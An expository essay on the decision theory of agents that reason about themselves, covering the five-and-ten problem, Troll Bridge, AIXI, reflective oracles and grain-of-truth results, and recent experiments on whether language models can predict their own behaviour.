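The first premise mentions other grounds because people often know what they will do by deciding to do it. An omniscient agent would have further evidence, such as the state of its brain and the laws of nature. The premise requires certainty because a writer who knows from experience that he will miss a deadline can still hope that this time will be different. Baker thinks an omniscient agent could not have such doubts. If it were 99.9% confident of each of a thousand independent truths, it would be only about 37% confident that all of them were true, which is too low for it to know that they all were.

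One objection to the first premise is that "I will do it" does not imply "I cannot do anything else". Baker replies that for this agent it does. Suppose the agent is certain that it will take the $10 and that it will do so by deciding to. It did not choose to have this certainty, so it cannot choose to give it up. A coherent agent with this certainty cannot decide to take the $5, and since it could take the $5 only by deciding to, it cannot take the $5.

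This shows that the agent's choice is settled, given what it already believes, but the belief may be true only because the agent is going to deliberate. Suppose a reliable oracle tells you that you will weigh up a job offer and turn it down. You may still turn it down because you weighed it up. Baker considers a similar objection from the philosopher Erik Carlson, and replies that it is unclear how deliberating could be rational when you know the conclusion. Deliberating would be pointless as a way of finding out what you will do. But if it also brings about the agent's act, it still has a purpose, and the first premise is doubtful.

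A different objection to the second premise is that an agent that never makes mistakes might do the right thing without deliberating. Baker's reply concerns his main target, the philosopher Michael Smith's theory that you ought to do whatever an omniscient and perfectly rational version of you would do or advise. Smith explains reasons for action by describing perfect deliberation, so he cannot easily do without it. The Bayesian ideal does not require deliberation, because it does not specify how an agent finds the best act.

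Smith could make the ideal agent ignorant of its own future acts. Baker objects that those acts follow from other things the agent knows, such as the laws of nature and its own motives, so it would have to be ignorant of those too or fail to draw an obvious conclusion from them. Smith could also make the agent slightly less than perfect in other ways, such as by removing its ability to deliberate, but the resulting agents might give conflicting advice, and Baker sees no principled way to choose among them.

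### The value of an act that will not happen

Even an agent that does not deliberate has to compare its options, and this is difficult if it is already certain which one it will take. In evidential decision theory, the value of an act A is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities given A:

V(A) = sum over states S of P(S given A) × u(A, S), where P(S given A) = P(S and A) / P(A).

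If the agent is certain that it will take the $5, its probability of taking the $10 is 0. The formula for the value of taking the $10 then divides 0 by 0, so that value is undefined.

Causal decision theory values an act by what it would bring about, and ignores what the act is merely a sign of. Joyce (2009), in *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory*, gives the formula

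U(A) = sum over hypotheses K of P(K) × u(A, K),

where each K is a complete hypothesis about how the things the agent cares about depend on what it does.

Evidential and causal decision theory give different answers to Newcomb's problem. An agent can take only a closed box, or take both it and an open box containing $1,000. A predictor that is right 99% of the time has already put $1,000,000 in the closed box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and nothing if it predicted that the agent would take both. In evidential decision theory, taking only the closed box is worth $990,000 and taking both is worth $11,000. In causal decision theory, taking both is always worth $1,000 more, because the choice cannot change what is in the closed box.

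The causal formula does not divide by P(A), so a probability of zero causes no arithmetical problem. But each hypothesis K still has to specify what the agent would get if it took the $10. People know that a $10 note keeps its value if they leave it on the table. A program that reasons only by proving theorems needs some other source for this knowledge. In ordinary logic, "if I take the $10, I get nothing" is true whenever the agent does not take the $10, and so is "if I take the $10, I get a million dollars".

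Another approach is to treat conditional probabilities as basic instead of defining them by division. Spohn prefers a model of this kind, in which each act comes with its own probabilities for what follows, and Hájek also favours basic conditional probabilities. They make sense in some cases where the condition has probability 0 but is logically possible. For example, the probability that a fair coin lands heads on every toss forever is 0, but if it does, the first toss is certainly heads. But if the agent's axioms prove that its program outputs "$5", then supposing that it outputs "$10" contradicts arithmetic, as does supposing that Mersenne's number is prime. The agent would need an account of impossible worlds to say what follows.

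### The five-and-ten problem

The five-and-ten problem shows how a program can go wrong by using proofs in place of such an account. The program knows its own code and knows that each note is worth its face value. It chooses as follows:

- It searches every proof of up to k characters for a proof of a sentence of the form "if I take the $5, I get x dollars, and if I take the $10, I get y dollars", where x is greater than y.
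- If it finds one, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10.

This looks like a cautious way to get the $10. But let F be the sentence "if I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get nothing".

1. Suppose F has a proof of at most k characters. The program's search will turn up this proof, or another of the same form, so the program will take the $5.
2. It will then get $5, so the first half of F is true. The second half is also true, because the program does not take the $10.
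3. So if F has a proof of at most k characters, F is true. The axioms can prove this for all k, because it follows from the program's code.
4. By Critch's bounded version of Löb's theorem, the axioms therefore prove F itself once k is large enough.
5. If the program took the $10, it would get $10 and F would be false. Since F is true, the program takes the $5.

The program has not proved anything false. It can also prove "if I take the $10, I get $10", which is consistent with F because the two sentences together imply only that the program does not take the $10. The program's mistake is to treat F as information about what the $10 is worth.

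Replacing proofs with probabilities does not solve the problem. Suppose an evidential agent is certain of every theorem and takes the $5 whenever the value of taking the $10 is undefined. If its axioms prove that it will not take the $10, it assigns probability 0 to taking the $10, so that value is undefined and it takes the $5. The axioms can prove this implication, so by Löb's theorem they also prove that the agent will not take the $10.

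### Acting against proofs of one's own choice

One repair, which researchers call playing chicken, adds a step before the agent compares payoffs. The agent looks for a proof that it will not take some option, and if it finds one, it immediately takes that option.

If the agent could prove F, it could combine F with "if I take the $10, I get $10" to prove that it will not take the $10. The rule would then make it take the $10, so step 1 of the argument fails. To find this combined proof, the agent has to allow slightly longer proofs when searching for proofs about its choice than when searching for proofs about payoffs. If the axioms are consistent, the agent never finds a proof that it will not take an option, because it would then take the option, and that would also be provable from the axioms. It therefore finds no misleading proof about payoffs and takes the $10. The rule also guarantees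 what Levi wanted, that the agent can never rule out one of its own options by proof.

An agent that plays chicken, taking any action it proves it will not take, cannot prove in advance what it will choose, even when a proof would be useful. A chess program could otherwise prove that it will never move a rook diagonally, but not if it applies this rule to every move it could physically make. The rule is also dangerous if the axioms or the proof search contain an error, because a car that wrongly proved it would not drive off a bridge would then drive off it.

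### Troll Bridge

Sam Eisenstat's Troll Bridge problem shows that this rule is not enough, even for an agent that uses probabilities. An agent can cross a bridge or stay where it is. If it crosses and its axioms are inconsistent, a troll will blow up the bridge. Staying is worth 0, crossing safely is worth 10, and being on the bridge when it explodes is worth −10.

Suppose the agent plays chicken and otherwise follows evidential decision theory. It is certain of every theorem and assigns probability 0 only to claims its axioms refute. Let Q be "if the agent crosses, the bridge blows up", and suppose the axioms prove Q. There are two cases.

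- If the axioms are inconsistent, the troll will blow up the bridge if the agent crosses, so Q is true.
- If they are consistent, they do not prove that the agent will stay, because it would then play chicken and cross. Its probability of crossing is therefore above 0. Since it is certain of Q, the value of crossing is −10, so it stays. Q is then true because the agent does not cross.

Either way, Q is true. The axioms are strong enough to formalize this reasoning, so they prove "if Q is provable, then Q". By Löb's theorem they also prove Q, so the agent stays. If the axioms are in fact consistent, the agent could have crossed safely.

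The agent cannot prove that its axioms are consistent, so it gives some probability to their being inconsistent. It expects to cross only if they are inconsistent. It would therefore treat crossing as overwhelming evidence that its axioms are inconsistent, although crossing could not make them so.

A causal decision theorist can use this distinction. If the agent thinks there is a 1% chance that its axioms are inconsistent, and treats this as a fact its choice cannot affect, then crossing is worth 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 10 = 9.8, so it crosses. The proof of Q no longer works, because the agent would cross even if it proved Q. But this solution requires a theory of which mathematical facts a choice can affect. The consistency of arithmetic seems to be an easy case. It is harder to say whether an agent's choice affects the output of another computer running the same program, which is also a mathematical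 fact.

### Random exploration

An agent can also keep every option possible by occasionally choosing at random. Suppose that in 1% of decisions it ignores its reasoning and tosses a coin to pick a note. If it cannot predict when this will happen, it cannot prove that it won't take the $10, so its probability of taking the $10 stays above 0. If it faces the decision repeatedly, it can also see what each note is worth.

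With the two notes, the agent takes the $5 in 0.5% of decisions, so it loses an average of 2.5 cents per decision. If the $5 option were replaced with driving off a bridge, the same policy would be fatal in one decision out of 200.

Random choices can also give misleading evidence. In a variant of the problem, the troll blows up the bridge only when the agent crosses at random. An agent that normally stays will cross only at random, so it will see an explosion every time it crosses and conclude that crossing is worth −10. An agent that normally crosses will see an explosion in only about 0.5% of its crossings and will value crossing at about 9.9. Each agent's experience supports what it already does, so the first may never discover that crossing on purpose is safe.

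### Limiting what the agent proves about itself

The remaining repair prevents the agent from using theorems about its own choice. The simplest way to do this is to keep the proof search short. The program in the five-and-ten problem would take the $10 if k were too small for the proof of F. But an agent with a short search may also miss real consequences of its acts.

A better method is to describe the world as a function of the agent's act, then try each act as an input. The function returns $5 for one act and $10 for the other, and the agent takes the $10 without predicting its own program's output. This resembles Spohn's preferred model, because the agent describes what follows from each act but assigns no probability to the act itself.

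The method works when someone has marked the place in the description where the agent's act goes. Marking it is harder if the world also contains copies of the agent. In a Prisoner's Dilemma between two copies of the same program, an agent that varies its own move while holding the other copy's move fixed will defect, and so will the copy, although both would do better by cooperating. To vary both moves together, the agent would have to recognize the copy, which might be written in another programming language. No program can determine in every case whether two programs always give the same output.

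## Can a universal learner include itself in its picture of the world?

AIXI, Marcus Hutter's model of an agent that can learn any computable environment, avoids the problem of finding itself in the world because it is separate from the world. It sends actions to the world and receives observations and rewards. Each of its hypotheses describes how the world turns those actions into observations and rewards, and none describes a world that contains AIXI.

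### How AIXI chooses

At each step AIXI takes an action a and receives a percept e, which consists of an observation and a reward r between 0 and 1. Write h for everything that has happened so far, and number the coming steps from 1 to m. AIXI takes the action a₁ with the highest value of

Σ(e₁) max(a₂) Σ(e₂) … max(aₘ) Σ(eₘ) [γ₁r₁ + … + γₘrₘ] × ξ(e₁…eₘ given h, a₁…aₘ).

Each Σ sums over the possible percepts at that step, weighted by their probability. Each max assumes AIXI will take the best action at that step, given what it has seen by then. The γ's are discounts, which shrink for later rewards so that the total stays finite. The full model takes the limit as m goes to infinity. This calculation is much like Shannon's backward search through the game tree, except that the other player is the world, and AIXI averages over its possible replies instead of assuming it will choose the best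 one.

The remaining term, ξ, is AIXI's forecast. It mixes the forecasts of every environment ν on AIXI's list:

ξ(e₁…eₘ given h, a₁…aₘ) = sum over ν of w(ν given h) × ν(e₁…eₘ given h, a₁…aₘ).

Before AIXI has seen anything, the weight w(ν) is 2^(−K(ν)), where K(ν) is the length in bits of the shortest program that specifies ν. Each extra bit halves the weight. AIXI then updates the weights by conditionalization.

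Suppose only two environments remain, with programs of 3 and 5 bits. Their weights are 1/8 and 1/32, so AIXI assigns them probabilities of 80% and 20%. In the simpler one, a machine's left lever gives a reward of 1 and its right lever gives 0.6. In the other, the left lever gives nothing and the right lever still gives 0.6. If AIXI maximizes only the next reward, it pulls the left lever, whose expected reward is 0.8. If it gets nothing, it rules out the simpler environment and pulls the right lever from then on.

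The weights also limit how wrong AIXI's predictions can be. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, use a known theorem that the total expected error of such a mixture, over all time, is at most −log w(μ), where μ is the true environment. In bits, this is K(μ). If a 1,000-bit program specifies the world, AIXI's total expected error is at most 1,000 bits however long it runs, so its forecasts must become accurate. But if the true environment is not on the list, its weight is 0 and the theorem gives no limit.

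### A player outside the game

AIXI's list contains every environment whose probabilities a program can approach from below, including all the computable ones and the mixture ξ. AIXI's choices are harder to compute, because AIXI has to find the largest of several values that a program can only approach. According to Meulemans and colleagues, no program can do this, even by making guesses that eventually settle on the right action. Such guesses can settle on the actions of a version of AIXI that accepts any action within a small margin of the best, but a world containing that version is still not on the list. So if the world contains a second AIXI, the first gives the true environment a weight of 0.

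AIXI's picture of the world also leaves out the machinery that chooses its actions. An environment can make AIXI's later actions ineffective or give low reward for them, but it cannot change how AIXI chooses them, because the max at each later step is part of AIXI's formula, not the environment.

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) illustrates the difference with two characters. Alexei is playing a video game. He sees it only through the screen, acts on it only through the controller, and can hold the whole game in his mind. Emmy acts in the real world. She has no fixed input and output channels, is smaller than her world, can reason about and improve herself, and is made of the same kinds of parts as everything around her. AIXI is a good theory of agents like Alexei, and Demski and Garrabrant want an equally good theory of agents like Emmy.

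Some of Emmy's difficulties are familiar. The five-and-ten problem arises because her choice is part of the world she is reasoning about, and the Löbian obstacle arises when she wants to build a better version of herself. She may also have trouble with her own parts. If she gives one of them the subgoal of making money and it cares about nothing else, it may work against her other goals.

Emmy's size is a separate problem. A Bayesian starts with complete hypotheses and discards those that fail, but Demski and Garrabrant argue that Emmy cannot store even one accurate, detailed model of a world bigger than her mind. She might still be able to store the laws of her world in full, since a short program can specify an enormous world and, by Kleene's theorem, a program can contain its own code. But she could not use those laws to trace everything that happens, because that would take more memory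 than she has.

Unlike an embedded agent, AIXI is therefore bigger than its worlds and can compute things that nothing in them can. Researchers studying learners that learn about each other have found a way to remove the difference in computing power.

### The grain-of-truth problem

In 1993 the economists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied Bayesian players in a game that repeats forever. Each player knows its own payoffs but not the others' strategies, which it learns about by watching them play. Kalai and Lehrer proved that the players eventually play almost as they would in a Nash equilibrium, where nobody can gain by changing only their own strategy. The theorem requires each player's beliefs to contain a grain of truth, meaning that the player assigns positive probability to the strategies the others actually use.

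This is easy to arrange for small classes of strategies. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, let strategy t cooperate until round t or until the opponent defects, and then defect forever. A player who believes that its opponent uses one of these strategies will cooperate until the opponent seems too likely to defect soon, then defect forever. This is also a strategy in the class, so two such players each have a grain of truth. But Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016) point out in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* that if we add tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move, the best response to the larger class is not in that class.

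Adding the missing strategy may solve the problem only temporarily. If we add Ann's best response to the strategies Bob considers possible, his beliefs change, and so does his own best response, which may be a strategy Ann has not considered. If we then add that strategy to the ones she considers, her best response changes, and the process starts again. A solution has to be a class of strategies that already contains the best responses of players who expect their opponents to use strategies from that class.

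John Nachbar proved in 1997 and 2005 that for many repeated games no class of strategies satisfies all of these conditions:

- Each player learns to predict the others.
- Simple changes to a strategy in the class, such as swapping the names of two actions, give another strategy in the class.
- For every strategy that randomizes, the class has a non-random one that takes only actions the first would take with more than some minimum probability.
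- Each player always has a response in the class that is close to the best.

In the game of matching pennies, two players each show one side of a coin. Ann wins if the sides match, and Bob wins if they differ. If each could predict the other's coin and respond well, both would win every round, which is impossible because each round has only one winner.

In 2001 Dean Foster and Peyton Young found that rational players may fail to predict each other even when they can randomize. A rational player in matching pennies randomizes only if heads and tails have exactly the same expected payoff. If we add a small random real number to each payoff, exact ties have probability zero, so the players almost certainly do not randomize. Then either they fail to predict each other, or at least one of them fails to exploit a correct prediction.

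### An oracle that answers questions about itself

The solution relies on a reflective oracle, which Benya Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano introduced in 2015. An oracle is an imaginary device that a program can consult for answers it could not compute. A reflective oracle takes questions of the form "Is the chance that machine T outputs 1 greater than p?" The machine T outputs 0 or 1, and it may toss coins and consult the same oracle. The oracle must answer yes if the chance is greater than p and no if it is less. If the chance is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random.

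To see why the randomness matters, take a machine that uses the oracle to check whether its own chance of outputting 1 is greater than 1/2. It outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no. Let q be the chance that the oracle answers yes.

1. The machine outputs 1 when the answer is no, so its chance of outputting 1 is 1 − q.
2. If that chance were above 1/2, the oracle would have to answer yes every time. Then q would be 1 and the machine would never output 1.
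3. If the chance were below 1/2, the oracle would have to answer no every time. Then q would be 0 and the machine would always output 1.
4. So the chance is exactly 1/2, and the oracle answers yes half the time.

A machine that asks about 0.7 instead of 1/2 has a chance of exactly 0.7, because the oracle must answer yes 30% of the time. The random answers remove the jump that would otherwise leave a self-referential forecast without a fixed point.

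The machine can still narrow down its chance of outputting 1 to any accuracy by asking the oracle about thresholds such as 0.3, 0.7 and 0.4, but it cannot find out which output it will produce. If a machine might run forever without any output, the oracle answers as if the probability of that happening were divided in some way between the outputs 0 and 1.

The original proof that reflective oracles exist did not show how to construct one. Leike and colleagues describe a program that gradually approximates a reflective oracle. At stage k, it has a provisional answer to each of the first k questions. Each answer is a probability of saying yes, and is a multiple of 1/2^k. The program checks these answers by running the machines the questions are about for k steps. It extends any set of answers that passes, and backtracks when no extension passes. Since each stage has only finitely many options,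 the program eventually stops backtracking to that stage, and its answers approach those of a reflective oracle. But we cannot tell from its output when it has stopped backtracking to a stage, so we don't know how far the current answers are from the final ones.

A reflective oracle therefore cannot solve the halting problem. If it could, a machine could use it to calculate that same oracle's answers in advance, without randomness, and then contradict the answer about itself.

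### What the oracle makes possible

A machine with access to a given reflective oracle can simulate a certain class of environments. Leike and colleagues prove that this class contains a Bayesian mixture of all its environments, as well as the agent that acts optimally on that mixture. To choose between two actions worth V and V′, both between 0 and 1, the agent builds a machine that outputs 1 with probability (V − V′ + 1)/2 and asks the oracle whether this probability is above 1/2. If the actions are worth 0.6 and 0.4, the probability is 0.6, so the oracle answers yes and the agent takes the better action. If they are worth the same, the probability is exactly 1/2 and the oracle may answer either way, but either action is optimal.

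This gives a version of AIXI that can learn about a world containing other agents of the same kind. Its class of environments includes every computable environment, so it is far larger than the classes in earlier examples.

*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) completes this work for Kalai and Lehrer's repeated games. The 2016 paper assumed that Kalai and Lehrer's theorem would apply, but did not construct the class of strategies the theorem needs. Wyeth and colleagues construct this class and prove that Bayesian players who know the game come to play almost as in a Nash equilibrium. In matching pennies, players who care mostly about the present round end up choosing heads about half the time. The players don't need to know that the others are Bayesian, contrary to what the earlier paper said.

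Nachbar's theorem does not rule this out, because the class fails his condition about non-random strategies. One strategy in the class queries the oracle in round t for the more likely action of machine number t, then takes the opposite action. Every non-random strategy in the class is some numbered machine, so in at least one round it takes an action that this contrary strategy is certain to avoid. Foster and Young's argument needs payoffs with arbitrary random real numbers added, which the class cannot include. The oracle can also divide the leftover probability of machines that never stop so that heads and tails have exactly equal value.

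When the players have to learn the game as well, a grain of truth is not enough. Leike and colleagues give an example in matching pennies. Ann plays heads, heads, tails over and over, and Bob always plays heads, so Ann wins two rounds out of three. Bob could win every round by playing tails, tails, heads. But each starts out nearly certain that any departure from their routine will bring a reward of 0 forever, so they never depart from it and never find out that this belief is wrong.

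Thompson sampling solves the problem by making the agent explore. The agent picks an environment at random according to its current beliefs, acts optimally for that environment for a while, and then picks again. Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), explains that this randomness makes the agent explore enough to learn about every environment in the class. In any computable game, the probability that each player's strategy is within a given margin of the best response then approaches 1. A program can approach these strategies, like the oracle, through guesses that eventually settle. They are therefore more computable than AIXI, but nobody could run them exactly.

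### Agents that forecast their own actions

The players above have beliefs about one another but not about their own actions, which they simply choose. In 2023 Elliot Catt and colleagues proposed Self-AIXI, which also has beliefs about its own strategy. It picks the action that would be best now if it then behaved as it expects to, rather than planning every later step. Because its past actions include such improvements on its expected behavior, it learns to expect more of them, and in effect it plans further ahead.

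For this to work, Self-AIXI's actual strategy has to be among those it considers, and its inventors did not prove that any class of strategies meets this requirement. Wyeth and colleagues show that the class of strategies computable with a reflective oracle does. The argument that Self-AIXI ends up planning as well as AIXI also needs a technical condition. The behaviour Self-AIXI expects of itself may earn less than the best possible behaviour, and the condition is roughly that an unusual action must not make this expected shortfall much larger. Meulemans and colleagues show that this condition fails for mixtures with AIXI's kind of prior.

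Self-AIXI keeps its beliefs about itself separate from its beliefs about the world. Meulemans and colleagues combine them. Their agent's hypotheses are universes, and each universe λ gives probabilities for the agent's actions as well as for its percepts. The agent's overall forecast, ρ, is a mixture of universes. It includes a self-model, ρ(a given h), which forecasts the agent's next action. When the agent acts, it updates its beliefs on the action:

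w(λ given h, a) = w(λ given h) × λ(a given h) / ρ(a given h).

AIXI, which has no such step, learns about the world from what follows its actions, whereas this agent treats the action itself as evidence about what kind of universe it lives in. It evaluates an option by what it would expect after learning that it had taken that option, as evidential decision theory recommends.

The update divides by ρ(a given h), so the agent must give every action a positive probability. Meulemans and colleagues call this a grain of uncertainty, and including one universe in which everything is random is enough to provide it. But the agent's estimates for actions it hardly ever takes may still be poor. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that is nearly certain to take the left path and would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. It expects going right to be a disaster, because it would do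 so only if it were malfunctioning. An agent that relies on a random universe may make a similar mistake, since going right may mostly be evidence that it lives in that universe.

Suppose the mixture gives positive weight to the true universe, which includes the agent. The main theorem is that, with probability one, the greatest difference between the probabilities that ρ and the true universe give to any future event approaches 0 as the agent's history grows. The agent's forecasts of itself, the world and other learners therefore all become accurate, even though the others keep changing as they learn. Unlike the true environment in AIXI's case, the true universe depends on the agent's own prior, because changing the prior may change the agent's behavior, which is part of the universe.

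Meulemans and colleagues ensure that the true universe has positive weight by using either a reflective oracle or a new oracle that answers questions about ρ, such as "Is the probability of this next bit greater than p?". They prove that the new oracle exists. It excludes the probability of machines that never stop from the forecasts, whereas a reflective oracle divides that probability arbitrarily. However, the new oracle works for only one prior at a time, limits how often a machine can consult it, and supports only agents that plan a limited number of steps ahead.

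### The twin Prisoner's Dilemma

An agent's own action can be evidence about another agent if the two might be alike. Suppose an agent plays one round of the Prisoner's Dilemma against an exact copy of itself. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets nothing.

Let p be the probability that the other player cooperates given that the agent does, and q the probability that it cooperates given that the agent defects. Cooperating is worth 2p, and defecting is worth 3q + (1 − q), or 1 + 2q. So cooperating is better when p − q is greater than 1/2. An agent that is certain it faces a copy has p = 1 and q = 0, so it compares 2 with 1 and cooperates. An agent that thinks the two choices are unrelated has p = q, so it defects.

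Meulemans and colleagues also consider agents that are copies of each other but don't know it. They play repeatedly, and each cares only about the current round. Each initially assigns probability α to the other being a copy, and otherwise assumes that the other's strategy is an independent draw from the same prior. Since they share a prior and break ties the same way, they always make the same move.

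Suppose both have defected in every round so far, and let m be the probability that a strategy drawn from the prior would have done this. If the players are copies, one draw has to produce the pattern, which has probability m. If they are not, two independent draws have to produce it, which has probability m². The probability that the other is a copy is therefore

αm / (αm + (1 − α)m²) = α / (α + (1 − α)m).

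A copy always makes the same move, while the move of an independent player has nothing to do with the agent's. So p − q equals the probability that the other is a copy, and the agent cooperates once this passes 1/2. With α = 0.2 and some made-up values for m, the agents defect three times and then cooperate:

| Rounds of mutual defection so far | m | Probability that the other is a copy | Next move |
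|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.20 | defect |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.33 | defect |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.45 | defect |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.56 | cooperate |

They keep cooperating, because each matching move raises the probability that they are copies. A smaller α can prevent this. If α is 0.05 and m never falls below 0.1, the probability never rises above about 0.34, and the agents defect forever even though they are identical.

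The outcome therefore depends on the prior. Meulemans and colleagues argue that a preference for simplicity favours a large α, since a universe with two identical agents takes about half as many bits to describe as one with two different agents of similar complexity. This is true when comparing one universe of each kind, but there are many more ways for two agents to differ than to be identical. Suppose each agent takes 100 bits to describe. Each universe with two different agents then has about 1/2^100 of the weight of a universe with identical agents, but there may be about 2^100 times as many such universes. The total weights of the two kinds could be similar, so simplicity alone does not determine α.

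Cooperation does not require an agent to include itself in its hypotheses either. Meulemans and colleagues show that two agents like AIXI will learn to cooperate if each starts with a high enough probability that its environment copies its move. Each then falsely believes that its cooperation causes the other's, but nothing it sees contradicts this. If that probability is too low, both end up defecting.

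### Embedded equilibria

In a Nash equilibrium, a player who considers changing strategy assumes that the others will keep theirs. Two copies of the same agent can't reasonably assume this about each other, so Meulemans and colleagues define equilibria without that assumption. In a subjective embedded equilibrium, each agent's strategy is the best response to its own beliefs, and those beliefs give the correct probabilities for everything that actually happens. Meulemans and colleagues prove that in repeated games their agents come as close as we like to such an equilibrium, provided that each gives the true universe positive weight.

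If both agents always cooperate, correct beliefs give defection a probability of 0, so the probability that one agent defects given that the other does is 0/0, which is undefined. Meulemans and colleagues define it using a limit. Suppose either both agents cooperate, with probability 1 − ε, or both defect, with probability ε. The conditional probability is then ε/ε = 1, and it stays 1 as ε shrinks to 0. Each agent therefore expects that if it defects, the other will too, and mutual cooperation is an equilibrium.

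Under a different limit, the small probability ε goes to the case where the agent defects and the other cooperates. The agent then expects 3 from defecting, so mutual cooperation is no longer an equilibrium. Both limits fit everything the agents observe. The stricter concept of an embedded equilibrium therefore adds a distribution, known to all the agents, over the ways their strategies might be related. This distribution determines what would follow an action that nobody takes. Every Nash equilibrium is also an embedded equilibrium for a suitable distribution, so mutual defection remains possible as well.

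The subjective version is very weak outside repeated games with known payoffs. Meulemans and colleagues prove that, for any environment and any non-random strategies, some set of beliefs makes those strategies a subjective embedded equilibrium. The agents can believe that any other action leads to disaster, as Ann and Bob did in matching pennies. So reaching such an equilibrium is no evidence that the agents are doing well.

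### How much the agent knows about itself

The machine that outputs the opposite of the oracle's answer has access to its own code and its exact probability of outputting 1, but it cannot predict its output. A better oracle could not change this, because the output depends on the oracle's random answer. A machine that always outputs 1 can use the same oracle to predict its output with certainty. The oracle gives a machine correct probabilities for its own output, and these allow full self-prediction whenever that is consistent.

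The agent in the convergence theorem starts with less and learns how it behaves by watching what it does. An observer with the same prior and history would make the same forecasts, so the agent has no privileged access to itself. It also cannot tell when its forecasts have become accurate. If it plans without limit, it considers every possible strategy and picks the best, so it does not use its self-model to choose. Agents that plan only a few steps ahead use the self-model to forecast what they will do after that. This fits Spohn's view that an agent can forecast its later acts but has no use for a probability of the one it is choosing. "Consistent uncertainty about oneself" describes this better than "self-knowledge", although the uncertainty can shrink to almost nothing when the agent's behaviour is regular.

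The agents also have to share an oracle. Suppose a machine asks the oracle whether its own chance of outputting 1 is greater than 1/2, and outputs 1 exactly when the answer is yes. It would be consistent for the oracle to always answer yes, always answer no, or answer yes half the time. Two agents with different oracles could therefore be certain of opposite outputs from the same machine. A shared oracle removes such disagreements before the agents have learned anything, which is a large part of why their beliefs about each other are compatible. Wyeth and colleagues find it hard to see how this assumption could be justified in general, though they suggest it might be reasonable for members of a common culture or for the parts of a single mind.

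Emmy's size is still a problem. A reflective oracle lets an agent be the same kind of thing as its world, but the agent still weighs infinitely many possible universes, one of which matches the whole world, including the agent's own calculations. If Emmy has room for only a few rough models, they may all be wrong, in which case the convergence theorem does not apply to her.

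## How well do current AI systems know and predict themselves?

Unlike the agents with reflective oracles, a language model (the kind of AI system behind chatbots) might predict itself better than an equally informed observer could, because its answers come from internal calculations that the observer does not see. Information that a system has about itself and that such an observer lacks is called privileged access. Since 2024, researchers have run many experiments to test whether language models have it, with conflicting results.

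### Comparing a model with a trained observer

*Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2025; first released in 2024) introduced the four-step test that most later work follows.

1. Researchers record a model's answers to thousands of short prompts, such as an unfinished sentence or a sequence of numbers.
2. They fine-tune the model (train it further) on questions about those answers, such as what the second character would be or whether the number would be even.
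3. They fine-tune a second model on the same questions and the same correct answers about the first model.
4. They ask both models about the first model's answers to new kinds of prompt.

Both models have seen the same evidence, so if the first predicts its own behavior better than the second does, it is presumably using information beyond that evidence. Both must predict without writing out any reasoning first. To check the predictions, the researchers give the first model the actual prompt in a separate conversation.

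Meta's Llama 3.1 70B predicted itself correctly 48.5% of the time, while OpenAI's GPT-4o, a more capable model, predicted Llama correctly only 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o scored 49.4% on itself, and Llama scored 36.6% on GPT-4o. With more data, GPT-4o's accuracy on Llama levelled off at about 35%, still below Llama's accuracy on itself. But the older GPT-3.5's advantage in predicting itself was less than one percentage point.

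Binder and colleagues then trained GPT-4o to answer prompts more like a different model, without further training on questions about itself. On prompts where the training changed its answer, its self-predictions matched the new answer 35.4% of the time and the old one 21.7%. If it had relied on a memorized record of its past behaviour, its predictions would have matched the old answer more often than the new one.

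Even so, the ability was limited. Before fine-tuning, the models did about as well as always guessing the most common answer to each type of question would. Afterwards they were still wrong about half the time. They could not predict the name of the main character in a story they would write, and fine-tuning did not consistently improve their results on tests of self-knowledge that were less similar to the training tasks.

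### Self-simulation and general knowledge

Binder and colleagues suspect that the models simulate themselves. A model asked for the second letter of its answer to "Near the summits of Mount" might internally arrive at "Fuji" and then pick out the "u". This would explain why the models did better with short answers than with stories, where a character's name may depend on many words the model has not yet written.

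Whether self-simulation counts as privileged access depends on what the observer is allowed to do. GPT-4o saw examples of Llama's answers but could not run Llama. Someone with a copy of Llama could give it the prompt and read off the second character, which takes little computation and is far more accurate than 48.5%. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) describes a stricter standard that Song and colleagues proposed in 2025. It requires a self-report to be more reliable than any method an outsider could use with no more computation. Llama's self-predictions would not meet this standard.

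A model's correct self-report may also rest on clues in its output that anyone can read. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026) recounts an experiment by Song and colleagues on temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words. Earlier work had found that a model could report its own temperature after writing a sentence. But when Song and colleagues asked for a "crazy" sentence, the model generally reported a high temperature whatever the real setting, and when they asked for a "factual" sentence, it reported a low one. Another model that read the same text could judge the temperature just as accurately.

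*Me, Myself, and π* (Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) reports a more favourable result on a set of tests called Introspect-Bench. The tests include predicting a particular word of a coming response, predicting a choice in an ethical dilemma, and guessing a secret word from clues written by another copy of the same model. Each of the ten models tended to predict itself better than the others predicted it (p = 0.021). But the other models had no training on the behaviour they were predicting, so this comparison is weaker than Binder and colleagues'. Two copies of a model may also do well with each other's clues simply because they make the same associations.

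For the ethical dilemmas, GPT-5.2 had to predict immediately what it would choose after reasoning at length. Its predictions were closer to its eventual choices than its immediate answers were, so it was not just reporting its first reaction. But it may not have been using knowledge of itself. In a smaller model, Naphade and colleagues found that asking for a prediction made the model spread its attention more widely over the text, which they think leads to a more careful analysis of the dilemma.

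Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, repeated the comparison with a trained observer, using questions about what causes a model's behaviour. The task is to predict whether a given edit to the input will change that behaviour. In one case, Google's Gemma misread a line of code in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed two parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b".

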